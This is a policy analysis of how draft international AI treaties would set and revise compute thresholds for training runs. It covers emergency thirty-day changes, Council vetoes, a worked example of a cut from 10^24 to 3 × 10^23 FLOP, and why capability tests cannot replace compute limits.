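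The limit on post-training deals with models that people already have. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many were free to download, so governments could not stop people from using them but could stop anyone from modifying them heavily. The draft does not state whether several post-training runs on one model count together, as they do under the EU AI Act. If each run counts separately, ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would total nine times the limit, although inspectors would have to approve each one.

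A fourth threshold requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an owner of unmonitored chips would struggle to complete a prohibited run.

The Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would manage these limits. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would appoint the Director-General for a four-year term and oversee the technical body. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The Council could admit other powerful states later, but each new member would also have a veto.

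### How Article III works

Article III lets the Director-General change a limit before the Council has agreed to it:

1. The technical body tests models that developers have trained within the limits, to see whether the thresholds still make sense.
2. The Director-General proposes a change.
3. If the change is urgent and "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General may put it into effect immediately. This power covers the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research, such as work on making general-purpose AI much cheaper to train.
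4. An emergency change lasts thirty days.
5. The change continues after that only if the Council approves it, so either the United States or China can end it.

The procedure for ordinary changes is less clear. Under Article III, the Director-General "proposes" them, which suggests that the Council must approve. Article XIV, on revisions, lets the technical body make such changes subject to the Council's veto, which suggests that a change stands unless a member objects. On the second reading, an ordinary change could remain in force without any action by the Council, but an emergency change could not.

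Parties outside the Council have no vote on either kind of change, and the Council can amend the agreement itself without their consent. They may recommend amendments, attend a review conference every three years and join the Council's discussions if invited. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, every member can object to a change in the schedules and vote on it.

### A cut from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP

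Suppose the technical body finds that a new model performs as well as an older one that took more than three times as much compute to train. The Director-General decides to immediately cut the limit from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A company with 100 H100s is partway through an approved training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which takes about 94 days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

| Date | Event | Limit on training runs (FLOP) |
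|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The company starts its run | 10^24 |
| 1 March | The Director-General cuts the limit when the run has used 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 3 × 10^23 |
| 8 March | The run reaches the new limit | 3 × 10^23 |
| 31 March | The thirty days end | 3 × 10^23 if both Council members approve, otherwise 10^24 |
| 5 May | The run would have finished without the cut | As decided on 31 March |

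The company would have to stop on 8 March, even if inspectors had already approved its whole run. The draft makes no exception for runs under way, and Article IV requires a government to halt any run it discovers above the thresholds.

If the United States or China rejects the cut, or they fail to agree by 31 March, the limit returns to 10^24 FLOP. A company whose run a government has halted still needs permission to restart from the technical body, whose head ordered the cut. If it gets permission that day, it finishes on 28 May, 23 days late. A company that had paused just below 3 × 10^23 FLOP could argue that it never broke the limit and needs no permission. If both Council members approve the cut, the company can finish only with a special exemption.

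A model completed before 1 March stays legal, because the thresholds apply to training and not to owning or running a model.

Cutting the FLOP threshold also weakens the limit on chips. Sixteen unmonitored H100s would need two years to exceed the old threshold but about seven months to exceed the new one. To restore the two-year margin, the Director-General would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to about five. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find, so each cut to the chip limit would make enforcement harder.

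Large data centres have the opposite problem, because they can do a great deal of computation in thirty days. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in 12 days, and one of 100,000 can do it in under three hours. If an emergency cut lapsed for an afternoon, a large data centre could complete a run more than three times the size the Director-General considered safe. The main protection would be the requirement that inspectors from both countries approve the run first.

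If the rules for the changeover are unclear, a government could misjudge how a lower limit applies to a training run already in progress. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, and it allows other states to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes.

### Raising, renewing and vetoing an emergency change

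The emergency clause does not limit the Director-General to lowering thresholds, and it requires the Council's approval only after thirty days. A Director-General could claim, for example, that defenders urgently needed a larger model to repair software that attackers were exploiting, and raise the threshold for thirty days. Scher and colleagues seem not to have intended this, since their notes describe the agreement as resistant to pressure to relax thresholds because the Council must approve.

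Temporarily raising the limit would be much more dangerous than temporarily lowering it. A reduction delays some training runs, but a model trained during an increase still exists after the old limit returns. In thirty days, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, 260 times the original limit. The power to raise the limit is also hardly needed, because another clause lets the technical body authorise larger runs for purposes such as safety tests and medical technology, subject to the Council's veto. Restricting the emergency power to reductions would therefore have little downside.

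The draft also does not prevent the Director-General from issuing the same cut again on the thirty-first day. The Council could recall a Director-General who did this repeatedly, but it acts by consensus, so a country that supported the cut could block the recall. The other country could still use its general veto over the technical body's decisions.

It is unclear whether that veto applies during the first thirty days. If it does, either country could end an emergency cut within hours, and the Director-General would have very little independent power. If it does not, a series of thirty-day cuts could keep a limit in place indefinitely against one country's wishes. A better clause would protect the first cut from a veto for thirty days and require the Council's approval to repeat it.

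### How other drafts would revise their limits

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of its text with the MIRI agreement, including the thirty-day power. But its Council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. If the members cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides.

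If all 15 members vote, eight votes would keep a cut in force, so neither the United States nor China could restore the old limit alone. This rule makes it more likely that a necessary cut stays in force, but less likely that both countries join, because the other members could hold their laboratories to a limit they had rejected. Scher and colleagues argue for a small Council because an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to approve changes.

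*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft, also starts with a ban above 10^24 FLOP. Systems above 10^21 FLOP would need safeguards such as outside audits. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban's threshold, but the articles on these reviews contain no voting rule. A future international agency would be responsible for adjusting both thresholds, but the parties promise only to negotiate its creation in good faith. Until it exists, nobody clearly has the power to change either threshold.

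Miotti expects the thresholds to fall over time as algorithms improve. The agency could also lift the ban if it obtained compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy superintelligence. Lowering a threshold would restrict more than it would under the MIRI agreement, because Miotti's ban covers possessing and using a system as well as developing it. If the parties lowered the threshold to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a previously lawful model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP would become illegal to keep, even if thousands of people had downloaded it.

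The two drafts also count operations differently. Miotti's definition of FLOP covers only operations on 32-bit numbers, so a developer that trained with shorter numbers could argue that its operations did not count. Under the MIRI draft, an inspector would convert the operations to their 16-bit equivalent and use either that figure or the actual number performed, whichever is higher.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "pause button" for large training runs. They recommend that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the threshold and that regulators have the power to act quickly. They cite the EU's delegated acts as a model. Their discussion of thresholds does not specify who appoints the panel or how it votes.

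They do suggest how experts could choose a new number. When a model reaches a given score on broad capability tests with less compute than the previous best, regulators could adjust the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues give no formula, but the simplest would be proportional:

New threshold = old threshold × (compute the new model used / compute the previous best used)

If the previous best model took 8 × 10^23 FLOP and the new one took 2.4 × 10^23, the ratio is 0.3, so a threshold of 10^24 FLOP falls to 3 × 10^23. The result depends on which tests the experts choose, and a developer that tuned its model to those tests could trigger an unnecessary cut in the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

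The proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) differ widely. The compute threshold for international rules ranges from 10^21 FLOP in Miotti's draft to 10^25 FLOP in one by the campaign group PauseAI. One treaty draft would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Suggested intervals between revisions range from a year to the "couple of months" that Heim and Koessler favour.

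Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The institutes could pause a dangerous project without changing the threshold, but only if the project's compute was above it.

| Draft | Who would change the threshold | Decision rule | Direction |
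|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Director-General for thirty days, then a Council of the United States and China | Consensus | Not limited |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Director-General for thirty days, then a Council of 15 | Majority if there is no consensus after 24 hours | Not limited |
| Miotti | A future agency, with yearly reviews by the parties | None given for changing the threshold | Expected to fall, but the agency may lift the ban |
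| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Regulators, with an expert panel | None in the discussion of thresholds | Expected to fall as algorithms improve |

Only the first two drafts in the table contain a procedure an official could follow. The other two explain why a threshold should change but leave the decision rule for later, and that rule would probably be the hardest part to negotiate.

### Why capability tests cannot replace a limit on compute

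Some proposals use capability as a trigger. According to Scholefield and colleagues, PauseAI's proposal covers models that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4, although the group admits that capabilities are hard to predict. Another proposal would ban models above an "unacceptable risk" threshold until adequate controls exist. Miotti's draft sets its thresholds in compute only "initially", and lets individual states add rules based on benchmark scores or dangerous capabilities.

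Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities. Their agreement's main obligation does this by banning superintelligence, regardless of how much compute it takes. They define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban resembles the general-purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors can identify a new nerve agent after an attack and strengthen the controls, but proof that someone had built a superintelligence might come too late for anyone to enforce the ban.

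A capability test comes too late to replace a compute limit, because it needs a model that is at least partly trained. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to supervise how people run it as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues think this would be much harder, because verifying that nobody is training a new model is easier than checking that an existing one is not doing something dangerous.

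Predicting capabilities before training would solve this problem, but nobody can do it reliably. MIRI points out that scaling laws assume that algorithms and data stay the same. If a ban on research stopped algorithms and data from improving, predictions might become good enough to guide the threshold, and the parties would then have better evidence for raising it.

Test results are also hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that failing a test of a dangerous ability means a model is probably safe in that respect, but passing does not necessarily mean it is dangerous. A model might answer biology questions well but be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti's example of more convincing evidence is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help, but researchers could run it only after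 the model existed. Old results may also become unreliable, because better prompting can make an existing model more capable without further training.

Tests are useful alongside a compute limit. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can request copies of a model during a monitored run and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities. It can also pause a whole class of runs, with no thirty-day limit on this power, though a Council member could presumably veto the order. The compute limit restricts how far a developer can go before anyone must rely on a test. It does not help if a model becomes dangerous before reaching the limit, which is why MIRI sets its limits so low.

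### Objections to a threshold that can change overnight

Governments may refuse to agree to obey a limit that an international official can change in a day. Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for their agreement yet, but argue that leaders would support it if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should be reason enough. They also describe gradual steps towards it, in which the United States and China first share information, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later accept binding limits.

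Their answer is more convincing for those two countries, which would each have a veto, than for everyone else. A party without a Council seat would have to accept changes it could not vote on. It could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. In return for joining, it could buy and use AI chips, which the parties would normally refuse to sell to states outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues leave Council membership to negotiation and expect powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their interests.

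Another objection is that a single veto can restore a dangerous limit. If experts cut the threshold because 10^24 FLOP has become enough for a dangerous model, the old threshold returns after thirty days if either the United States or China does nothing. Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as protection against governments that want to weaken the rules. It does stop a government from loosening a strict limit that is already permanent, but it also lets one government keep an old limit that has become too high.

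The drafters could instead keep an emergency cut in force until both countries agreed to lift it. The Director-General could then impose a permanent cut with only one country's support, and the other country would probably not accept that power when negotiating the agreement.

The veto may be less harmful because inspectors from both countries must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP. If China restored the 10^24 limit against American wishes, American inspectors could still refuse each Chinese run between 3 × 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and China could refuse American runs in return. These refusals would prevent large runs, but through repeated confrontations at individual data centres instead of a common rule.

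Frequent cuts could also make investment worthless. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the parties would need to repeat the example's cut about every 13 months. If it fell tenfold a year, they would need to do so about every six months. Scher and colleagues respond that their agreement also bans research into more efficient training, which should slow the decline and reduce the need for cuts. But they also cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention on that scale would justify lowering a limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

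However, the losses from each cut would be fairly small. A company that had to abandon a run just below the old limit would lose about a million dollars' worth of computing, and it could still use its chips to run existing models. Most of the losses would come at the start, when the agreement stopped laboratories from training larger models and left them with far more chips than they could use for permitted work. Later cuts to the permitted cluster size could affect many small owners, but they could move their chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely while still owning them.
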